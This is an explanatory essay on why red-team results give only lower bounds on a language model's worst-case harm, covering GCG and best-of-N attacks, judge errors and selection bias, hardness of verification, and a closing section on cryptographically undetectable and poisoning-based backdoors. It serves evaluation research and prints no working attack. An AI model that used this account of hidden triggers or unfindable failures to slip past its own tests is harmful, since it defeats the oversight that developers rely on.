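# The gap between the worst prompt a red team finds and the true worst-case prompt

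## The worst-case prompt and the worst prompt found

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before an outsider does. A language model is a program that writes text in response to a text input, called the prompt. The red team looks for prompts that make the model do something its developer wants it never to do, such as give usable instructions for making a toxic gas. The developer reports the result and often trains the model further on the prompts that worked.

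Readers of a red-teaming result need to distinguish the worst prompt the red team found from the worst prompt that exists. The two may be the same, but in most real cases nobody can check.

### What red teams do, and why the worst prompt matters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A red team can adapt its inputs to the system it is testing, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model.

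Early red teams worked largely by hand. The AI company Anthropic released a collection of 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote test questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) flagged the offensive answers. Half a million questions to a DeepMind chatbot drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

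*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more recent human exercise with a narrower goal, which tested filters that guard a language model. Red-teamers received eight harmful queries and access to the guarded model, and they looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that draws detailed answers to all eight. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score that a model without safeguards obtained.

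Searching for one universal strategy makes sense because some users are trying to cause harm. The average rate of bad answers across prompts is a reasonable measure for users who mean no harm and only occasionally get a bad answer by accident, since multiplying it by the number of queries gives the expected number of bad answers. It is the wrong measure for attackers, because they choose their prompts. Once an attacker finds a prompt that works, they can reuse it and share it, and the model's good behaviour on every other prompt gives no protection.

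How much the worst prompt should count also depends on how bad one success is. If the harm is a rude remark, the average probably matters most. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses risks where "even a single failure can be catastrophic", and its running example is instructions for making chlorine gas.

### Definitions and one inequality

The *prompt set*, written $X$, contains all the inputs an attacker is allowed to use. One choice of $X$ is a single harmful request followed by any string of twenty tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Another is every text that fits into the model's input. In training, the attack often determines the choice. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, refers to a search space determined by the attack in use. The choice matters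 because a result about added strings does not cover paraphrases.

The *harm score* $h(x)$ is the number that says how bad the model's behaviour on prompt $x$ is. A language model usually samples its answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. For this reason the harm score is often the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to the prompt shows the harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues define it, in slightly heavier notation, as

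$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{model}(x)}\,[B(o)]$$

where $o$ is an answer that the model samples for prompt $x$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such answers, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Whoever or whatever decides on $B(o)$ is the *judge*: a person, a written rule or another model.

The *attacker* is the search procedure that proposes prompts, whether a human team or a program. Its *search budget* is what it may spend, in attempts, model queries, computation or hours. Suppose the budget stretches to $n$ prompts, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The *found maximum* $m$ is the highest harm score among those $n$ prompts, the *true maximum* $M$ is the highest harm score over all of $X$, and

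$$m = \max_{i \le n} h(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} h(x) = M.$$

The inequality holds for any model and any attacker, because the prompts tried are members of $X$ and the largest number in part of a collection cannot exceed the largest number in the whole. The *gap*, $M - m$, is therefore never negative. It is zero only if the search has tried a *worst-case prompt*, meaning one that reaches the true maximum. Further attempts either shrink the gap or leave it unchanged. The inequality doesn't determine how large the gap is.

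It holds for the true scores of the prompts, but a red team sees only estimates, which can differ greatly from the true scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak added. With one answer per request, generated by always choosing the likeliest next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A red team can therefore test a prompt, see a refusal and wrongly record a score of zero.

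A red team's estimate for the worst prompt it found can also exceed the true maximum, unless the team samples its highest-scoring prompts again and checks the judge's verdicts. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high by chance, and Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier produces false alarms as well as misses.

### The objective that training aims at

Adversarial training means training a model to behave well on the prompts that an attacker finds against it. Its stated goal involves the true maximum:

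$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\Big[\max_{x \in X(r)} h_\theta(x)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $h_\theta(x)$ is the harm score of prompt $x$ on a model with those parameters. $r$ is a harmful request drawn from a distribution $D$, and $X(r)$ is the set of prompts an attacker can build from $r$ while keeping its intent, for example by rewording it or appending text. The inner maximisation finds the highest-scoring prompt for each request. The formula then averages these highest scores over the requests, and the outer minimisation chooses the parameters that make the average as small as possible. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) writes the goal for language models in essentially this form.

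Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) brought the min-max objective into neural network training through image classification, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In their version, a correctly labelled picture takes the place of the request. The allowed set holds every picture that differs from the original by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the score is the loss, the penalty for a wrong label. The formula appealed to them because it isn't tied to any particular attack. If the loss is small at the inner maximum, it is small for every allowed change to the picture, so no allowed attack can fool the network, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

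That guarantee depends on the inner maximum being the true one. In practice, training uses the largest value some attack finds, because finding the true maximum is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general), as Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Training therefore lowers the average of the values the attack finds, not of the true maxima. Because the formula averages over requests, a model can also reach a low value overall and still fail badly on one rare request.

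*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) gave an early warning about this substitution. It compares the true adversarial risk, which is the average of the true maximum loss on each example, with the risk that one particular attacker measures. The difference, which the paper calls the model's "obscurity" to that attacker, is the gap averaged over examples. A defence can lower the measured risk by making the model more robust or by making its failures harder for that attacker to find, and the measured number looks the same either way.

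To see which of the two had happened, they attacked several published defences again with stronger searches. One defence, which cleans up photographs before the network classifies them, fell from 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation to 0% under the stronger one. Another fell from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to 47%, which is some evidence in its favour, though the result covers only the attacks they ran.

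Uesato and colleagues also point out that measuring risk with a weak attacker differs from ordinary testing. A model's average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of its average loss in general, so more test data brings the estimate closer to the truth. A weak attacker underestimates the risk on average, and running the same attacker on more examples makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

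### Successes and failed searches

If a red team finds a prompt with a harm score of 0.9, and the score survives re-checking, then the true maximum is at least 0.9, regardless of how the team found the prompt or how many others it tried. This does not show that 0.9 is the maximum, because a worse prompt may exist that the team did not find. Mądry and colleagues make the same point about images, writing that one can never be certain that an attack has found the "most adversarial" example.

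If the highest score the search finds is 0.02, the true maximum is at least 0.02 and could be anything up to 1, because the search did not score the untried prompts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes of classifiers that "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about red teaming in general, and adds that the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model has access to tools.

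When capable people search for a long time and find no bad prompt, their failure is evidence that none exists only to the extent that they would have been likely to find one. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking of any evaluation whether it would detect adversarial inputs if the model had them. Answering that question requires evidence beyond the failed search itself.

### A case with 10,000 prompts

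For example, a prompt set might contain 10,000 prompts, one of which has an elicitation probability of 0.9. All the others score 0.02 or less, and many score exactly 0.02. The red team can test 500 different prompts, which it picks at random. For simplicity, it measures every score exactly.

The chance that the bad prompt is among the 500 is 500/10,000, or 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the found maximum is 0.02, the true maximum is 0.9 and the gap is 0.88. Reporting 2% as the worst result found would then be accurate, but reporting it as the worst case would be false. The average would not have revealed the bad prompt either, since over all 10,000 prompts it is at most 0.0201, almost the same as it would be without the bad prompt.

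With the same numbers, a clean result should change the red team's estimate very little. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 50% chance that a bad prompt existed. The search is certain to come back clean if there is no bad prompt, and has a 95% chance of coming back clean if there is one. By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the probability that a bad prompt exists from 50% to about 48.7%. A clean search of 5,000 prompts would lower it to one in three. To get it just below 5%, the team would have to test 9,500 of the 10,000 prompts.

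Assuming that the red team can measure each prompt's score exactly makes its job look easier than it is. If it samples one answer per prompt, 500 prompts that each score 0.02 will produce about ten harmful answers, and each of those ten prompts will look as bad as the 0.9 prompt would. The red team can tell them apart only by sampling each prompt repeatedly.

Real attackers follow leads instead of picking prompts at random, but they do no better than random if nothing about the 9,999 milder prompts points towards the bad one. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) likens red teaming that uses a ready-made harm classifier to finding a needle in a haystack, and adds that in practice the red team often has only a vague description of the needle.

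### Three claims that a clean result might support

After its 500 clean tests, the red team could claim that none of the prompts it tried scored above 2%. This claim depends only on accurate scoring. It is true, but not very useful for deciding whether to release the model, because users will type other prompts.

The team could also make a claim about a distribution of prompts, for instance that at least 99% of the prompts in the set score 2% or less. The team has good grounds for this claim, because if 100 or more of the 10,000 prompts scored higher, a random search of 500 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The claim also happens to be true, and the prompt that scores 0.9 is in the remaining 1%. A statement like this about untested prompts, made with a stated confidence, is a *coverage claim*. It assumes that the team drew its prompts at random from a known distribution, and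 it applies to future prompts only if they come from the same distribution.

The measured failure rate can depend heavily on the distribution of test prompts. When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, the same chatbot that had failed on 3.7% of the original questions failed on more than 40% of the new ones. They therefore treat a run with no failures only as evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". Jones and colleagues use the term "worst-query risk" for the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts drawn from a distribution. Despite its name, this quantity depends on the distribution and the number of draws, and it can be far below the true maximum over all prompts.

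The last claim is that the true maximum over all prompts in the set is at most 2%. This claim matters most when an attacker can choose any prompt in $X$, and a single counterexample refutes it. Random draws cannot establish it. Establishing it requires either testing every prompt or finding a *certified bound*, a mathematical proof of an upper limit on the harm score over the whole prompt set. Without such a proof, the red team could test 9,999 of the 10,000 prompts and find nothing above 2%, and the last one could still score 0.9.

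## How a search arrives at its worst prompt, and where it goes wrong

A red team usually works in a loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, sends them to the model, scores the answers, keeps the highest-scoring prompt and builds new candidates from it. The loop ends when the budget runs out or a prompt scores high enough. A person who rewords a request after every refusal works the same way.

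The loop can miss the worst prompt or discard it at any step, so the search ends with a milder one. The scores can also be too high. The number the red team reports may then exceed the true maximum, in which case it isn't a valid lower bound.

### Proposing candidates

An attack can find only the kinds of prompt it can generate. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used automated attack from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string by swapping tokens. It never rewords the request itself, so if the worst prompt is a rewording, GCG will not find it, however long the search runs. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 11 measured how varied their attacks were.

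Even a single family of prompts is far too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{15} \approx 4 \times 10^{67}$ possible strings of 15 tokens. When Wan and colleagues ran GCG, using less compute than the original setting, they allowed 100 steps with 64 candidates per step, or at most 6,400 strings per request. A search that small can only succeed if the scores of the strings it tries help predict where better ones are.

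GCG relies on good strings being close to other good strings. A string of 15 tokens has about 480,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. If none of them scores higher, the search has reached a local maximum, and an attacker that accepts only improvements is stuck there, even if changing two tokens at once would do much better. There are more than 100 billion ways of changing two tokens, so checking them all is not a realistic option. Starting again from other strings helps, but each restart can get stuck too. (Some bad prompts may have no informative neighbours at all, and no feasible search would find those.)

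Even 480,000 neighbours are too many to test at every step, so GCG uses the gradient to pick a shortlist. The gradient predicts how the score would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token inside the model. Swapping one token for another changes those numbers a lot, so the prediction can be badly wrong, and the shortlist may leave out a swap that would have helped.

### Scoring something other than harm

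Many attacks score each prompt on a single answer, so they miss prompts that only sometimes draw a harmful answer. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues added repeated sampling to existing attacks, success rates rose by up to 37% (*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, 2025).

Harm is hard to score during a search, particularly for an attacker that needs a gradient, so the search maximises a stand-in. GCG maximises the likelihood that the model begins its answer with a set phrase agreeing to the request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* argues that a model that has started by agreeing will probably go on to comply. Aiming for one particular harmful text would have tied the attack to a single request.

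A prompt can score high on the stand-in even when the answer does little harm. In one answer that Wan and colleagues labelled, the model agreed to a bomb-making request but then gave a recipe for a sauce. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a search designed to make a list of standard refusal phrases unlikely. It succeeded by getting Llama 2 to answer in mock-Shakespearean English, but several of the answers were still refusals, in words that weren't on the list.

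A model can also give a harmful answer that opens in some other way, and then the stand-in is low even though the answer is harmful. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) measured how likely several models were to reply to a harmless request for a blog post with an agreeing phrase of this type. The likelihood varied widely between models and was extremely low for many safety-trained versions, probably because their training data included answers in a similar format. It will be hard for an attack to get that phrase from such a model, whether or not the model is safe.

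If $\hat{x}$ is the prompt that the search keeps, its true harm score falls short of the true maximum by

$$M - h(\hat{x}) = (M - m) + (m - h(\hat{x})).$$

The gap, $M - m$, comes from prompts the search never tried. The other term, $m - h(\hat{x})$, is positive when the search tried a more harmful prompt but ranked $\hat{x}$ above it. More attempts can shrink the gap, but they may not improve the ranking if the stand-in is poor.

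### Stopping too early

Most searches stop after a fixed number of steps. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whether that is enough on image classifiers, where a search takes little enough compute to run for longer. They ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard testing package, well past the default limit. The default had usually stopped the search before it reached its best value. The number of steps needed varied from image to image, and even the extended limit of 500 or 1,000 steps was sometimes too low.

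They also found that different search methods and objectives led to different kinds of solution, and they recommend pooling the results of several. Adversarial training has the same weakness. If the search stops at a poor maximum, the gradient that updates the model can point in a misleading direction.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Everything so far makes the result too low. Selection makes it too high. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts, each with a true elicitation probability of exactly 1%, so that the true maximum among them is 1%. The red team samples 20 answers to each prompt and reports the highest share of harmful answers. For any one prompt, the chance of three or more harmful answers is one minus the chances of none, one and two:

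$$1 - 0.99^{20} - 20(0.01)(0.99)^{19} - 190(0.01)^2(0.99)^{18} \approx 0.0010.$$

That is small, but there are 1,000 prompts, and the chance that at least one of them reaches three is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0010)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

So in about 63% of such searches, the red team would report a worst prompt with a success rate of 15% or more, at least fifteen times the true rate. In almost every search it would report 10% or more, because at least one prompt is almost certain to give two harmful answers.

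This noise can also hide a prompt that really is worse. A prompt with a true probability of 5% would have a 36% chance of producing no harmful answers in 20 samples, and only about a 7.5% chance of producing three or more. A lucky 1% prompt would usually beat or tie it.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. The usual 95% lower limit for three harmful answers out of 20 is about 4.2%, still four times the true value, because the calculation assumes that the red team chose the prompt before seeing its answers. To meet that assumption, the red team can choose its worst prompt, discard the answers that led to the choice, sample new ones and report a lower confidence limit from the new sample alone.

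With 500 fresh answers, a prompt with a 1% true probability of a harmful answer would typically give about five harmful ones, and the 95% lower limit would be about 0.4%. A prompt with a true probability of 15% would give about 75, and the limit would be about 12%. Either limit is a valid lower bound on the true maximum at 95% confidence, provided the judge is right. If the team re-tests several finalists and reports only the highest limit, the selection problem returns, unless the team makes each limit stricter to allow for the number of finalists.

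Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured the equivalent effect in ordinary benchmark tuning, where developers look for the prompt that gets the most exam questions right (*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They compared eleven models on mathematics and law questions. Scoring the best prompt on the same questions used to select it gave results that were, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above a common reference. Part of the difference arises because the reference averages over several shortlisted prompts instead of using only the winner. In their simulations, the overstatement grew with the number of candidate prompts. A red team could easily see a larger effect, since it may try thousands of prompts and collect only a few answers to each.

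### Judges that raise false alarms

Re-sampling corrects for luck in the model's answers, but not for the judge's errors. Red-teaming exercises are usually summarized by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals that the judge marks as achieved. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers, which GCG had drawn from two Llama models. One of the researchers had labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 successes. The table gives the errors of five judges relative to those labels. The last column, calculated from the false-alarm rate, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers if the errors were independent.

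| Judge | False alarms, of 992 | Misses, of 48 | At least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 (0.6%) | 21 | 45% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 8 (0.8%) | 9 | 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 (2.0%) | 3 | 87% |
| Matching against a list of refusal phrases | 27 (2.7%) | 7 | 94% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 (4.5%) | 35 | 99% |

An error rate of 0.6% is negligible for a single answer, but over 1,000 harmless answers it makes at least one false alarm almost certain. If a search collects 10,000 answers, five of them harmful, a judge with that error rate will flag about 60 harmless ones. Even if it also catches all five harmful answers, more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. A red team that takes the highest-scoring answer as its worst result is therefore quite likely to pick a false alarm.

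Real errors aren't independent. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human labeler did not, and 32 of these matched the list of refusal phrases. Most were refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons, and the judge, which sees only the answer, flagged them for mentioning weapons. For a request like that, a false alarm may occur within a few attempts and recur in fresh samples, which then seem to confirm it. Other requests may never produce one. The labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth.

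A search tends to turn up the cases that judges find hard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on the output of five attacks against four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was severe because people had labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. But a search also picks its worst prompt from those with flagged answers, so a judge's accuracy on obvious refusals does little to help it pick correctly.

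One of the five attacks, best-of-N, sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flagged answers that were actually harmful. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as attacks continued optimising, although the filtering may explain part of that. Combining judges did not reliably fix the problem, because nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict for some requests.

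Collecting several flagged answers per goal before declaring success makes it more likely that the success is real. If 30% of the answers a judge flags are real successes, one flagged answer has a 30% chance of being real, while five independent ones have an 83% chance of including at least one real success. For the single worst prompt in a report, it is safer to have people read a fresh sample of its answers.

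Those readers need to know what they are looking for. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judging methods on 154 deliberately false answers that models gave instead of refusing. Five existing methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successful attacks. The paper's own method, which checks each step of an answer against web searches, still counted 42%. The paper did not independently verify that every answer was wrong. Whether these verdicts are mistakes depends on the definition of $B(o)$. A useless recipe counts as a failure if the developer wants the model to refuse, but not if the developer wants to know whether an attacker gained anything.

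### Comparing attack success rates

Two success rates may differ because the judge makes different errors on different models. If a true share $\alpha$ of answers is harmful, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected success rate with one answer per request is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

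where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, as developers hope it is, the reported rate is mostly the false-alarm rate. In their example, two systems both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected rates are 46% and 60% because the judge errs in different directions. Something similar happened in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. By the human labels, GCG succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look twice as vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%, while the HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 higher, at 4.4% against 1.9%, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

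The number of attempts matters at least as much. The attack success rate after $N$ attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once when given $N$ attempts at each. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG on one Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang's attack was allowed 392 answers per goal and GCG only one. A goal with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

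To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, on a setting that makes its answers unusually random. With no jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on that model with about the same number of attempts, though with a different judge. The requests were also part of the problem, since Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if the model complied.

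*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that a harm rate depends on the search procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (what the attacker wants and can do) and the sampling method, as well as on the model itself. Changing any of the first four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

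## Why search alone cannot bound the worst case

A short counting argument shows that a red team's result would set no upper limit on the true maximum, even with exact scores, a perfect judge and a well-designed search.

### One bad prompt hidden at random

Suppose exactly one prompt in $X$ has a harm score of 1 and all the others score 0. The bad prompt is equally likely to be any of the $|X|$ prompts. The attacker knows all this and can test $B$ prompts, choosing each one based on the earlier scores.

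Being adaptive doesn't help. Until the attacker hits the bad prompt, every score is 0, so it learns only that the prompts it has tried are harmless. An attacker with a fixed rule therefore works through a list that anyone could write down in advance: its opening prompt, the prompt it picks after one zero, the prompt it picks after two zeros, and so on. The list holds at most $B$ different prompts, so

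$$P(\text{the search finds the bad prompt}) \le \frac{B}{|X|}.$$

An attacker that makes random choices is in effect picking one of these lists at random, so the same limit applies. For strings of 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a billion tests would have about a $3 \times 10^{-59}$ chance of success.

*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys results of this kind. If a set $X$ has a single hidden optimum and all other candidates score the same, the best method is to try candidates in random order without repeats, which takes $(|X|+1)/2$ tests on average. For strings of 100 bits, that is about $6 \times 10^{29}$ tests. But if the score were the number of bits that match the hidden string, flipping one bit at a time would find it in at most 101 tests. The set is the same size, but the search is faster because the scores of wrong strings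 provide information about the hidden one.

The same argument limits what a red team can claim. Suppose it wants a rule that turns search results into an upper limit on the true maximum and is wrong at most 5% of the time, whatever the model. A model with no bad prompt produces only zeros. A model with one bad prompt, hidden at random, produces the same zeros unless the search hits that prompt, which happens with probability at most $B/|X|$. If the rule gives the flawless model a limit below 1 with probability $p$, it therefore gives the flawed model a false limit with probability at least $p - B/|X|$. This can't exceed 5%, so $p$ can be at most 5% plus $B/|X|$. Unless the search covers a sizeable share of $X$, a rule that is reliable for every model will rarely give the developer of a flawless one a limit below 1.

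Real failures probably aren't scattered like this, and many have informative neighbours. But a red team that relies on this is making an assumption about the model that it cannot check on prompts it hasn't tried.

### The smoothness assumption

The simplest useful assumption is that similar prompts have similar scores. Formally, the harm score is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if

$$|h(x) - h(y)| \le L \cdot \text{distance}(x, y)$$

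for every pair of prompts. Suppose every prompt in $X$ lies within distance $r$ of one that the red team has tested. The worst-case prompt then has a tested prompt $x_i$ within $r$ of it, and

$$M \le h(x_i) + Lr \le m + Lr.$$

If $m$ is 0.02, $L$ is 2 and $r$ is 0.05, the true maximum is at most 0.12, even counting prompts nobody tested.

Search would need too many tests to cover the space of prompts. Suppose $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 describe each prompt, and the distance between two prompts is the largest difference in any one number. Testing every combination of ten evenly spaced values (0.05, 0.15 and so on) puts every prompt within 0.05 of a test. This takes $10^d$ tests. For $d = 20$, they would take about three million years at a million tests per second. Halving the distance to 0.025 would multiply the number of tests by about a million.

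A cleverer search can skip some of the grid. Where a tested score is far below the maximum, the function needs room to climb, so the search can ignore a wide area around that point. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, showed that the number of tests needed to find a maximum and certify it to within $\varepsilon$ is nearly proportional to

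$$\int_X \frac{dx}{(M - h(x) + \varepsilon)^d}.$$

If the score is the same everywhere, the denominator is at its minimum at every point, and the number of tests needed rises to about $(L/\varepsilon)^d$, as many as the full grid. The first test finds a maximum, but the rest are needed to rule out a higher score elsewhere. Developers want a model whose harm score is close to zero everywhere, and certifying such a model takes the most tests.

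The bound also requires a known $L$, and Bachoc and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely know the exact constant in practice. Testing can show that $L$ is large, by finding two nearby prompts with very different scores, but no number of similar scores can set an upper limit on it, because $L$ is itself a maximum over all pairs of prompts.

The meaning of distance is also unclear for text. One option is to count the tokens that differ between two strings. If swapping a single token can turn a harmless prompt into one that scores 1, then $L$ is at least 1, and the limit $m + Lr$ is useless unless the red team tests every string. Suppose instead that one swap could never change the score by more than 0.1. A limit of $m + 0.1$ would then require every string to be within one swap of a tested string. Each test of a 15-token string covers about 480,000 neighbours, so the red team would need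 at least $8 \times 10^{61}$ tests.

Another option is to measure distance between the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Most language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through an operation called self-attention. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the standard version has no finite $L$ if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A real model's inputs are bounded because there are finitely many of them, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. For bounded inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives an $L$ for self-attention that grows at most like the square root of the number of tokens.

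So a finite $L$ exists, but it may be far too large to use. The simplest way to bound $L$ for a whole network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If each of 30 layers could double a difference, the product would be about a billion, and every prompt would have to be within about a billionth of a unit of a tested prompt for the limit to be useful.

### Reading the weights

The counting argument applies to an attacker who can only test prompts. A developer also has the weights (the model's parameters), which determine every prompt's score, so in principle it could calculate the true maximum. The amount of computation required makes this difficult.

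Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Reluplex* for networks of rectified linear units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once an analyst fixes which units are passing numbers on, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient on all of them.

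Strictly, "NP-complete" describes the question of whether a bad input exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the opposite question, whether every input is acceptable, is coNP-complete. When a red team finds a bad input, that input is a short proof that anyone can check. An unsuccessful red team has no such proof that every input is acceptable. Even if every input is acceptable, there may be no short proof of it, and most computer scientists believe that for some networks there isn't one.

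The problem is hard even with a single input. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), deciding whether the output stays below a threshold is coNP-complete even when the input is one number between 0 and 1 and each layer is at most four units wide. Checking a grid of inputs would take little compute if $L$ were small, but a deep network's output can rise and fall so many times between 0 and 1 that $L$ becomes enormous. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any constant factor is hard in general.

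These theorems concern the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier. Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs, and proved several properties. One was that the system always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. The proofs were possible because many of the units did not matter for them.

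### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptography gives stronger results than NP-completeness because it relies on problems believed to be hard in almost every instance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses such problems to prove that whoever trains a model can hide a *backdoor* in it, a behaviour that only special inputs, called triggers, set off. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the program approves it.

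"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a red team that can only query the backdoored and original versions cannot efficiently find even one input on which they differ.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that, for certain simple training methods, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and the training data. If someone could do the same with a method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, any efficient test that certified a robust classifier would almost always certify a backdoored one too, even though a slight change to any input could make the backdoored one fail.

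A backdoor can be undetectable even though outsiders can find inputs as bad as those it provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that for one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger failures than the key provides. Their theorem rules this out for a restricted class of networks, simpler than language models. In those networks, the key-holder can produce at will pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output, and under standard assumptions no efficient search without the key finds failures of comparable strength.

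There is less evidence for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to language models as far from practical because it relies on very computationally intensive cryptography. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a construction by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that writes the hidden trigger condition directly into a model's weights.

Kaneko also proved a limit on such backdoors. Suppose the attacker can influence the model only by adding labelled examples to its training data. The model then has to learn the trigger condition from those examples, and a defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the condition. A condition that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard to install this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender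 both succeeded when the condition was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was hard. The theorem doesn't help a red team find its first trigger, because it assumes the defender already has examples.

### Whether an unfindable prompt matters

A developer could reasonably object that most of these failures exist because someone planted them, as researchers did for the Sleeper Agents experiment and for a backdoor-finding competition. A developer that trusts its staff and protects its weights may consider sabotage unlikely. It could add that a prompt nobody can find does little harm.

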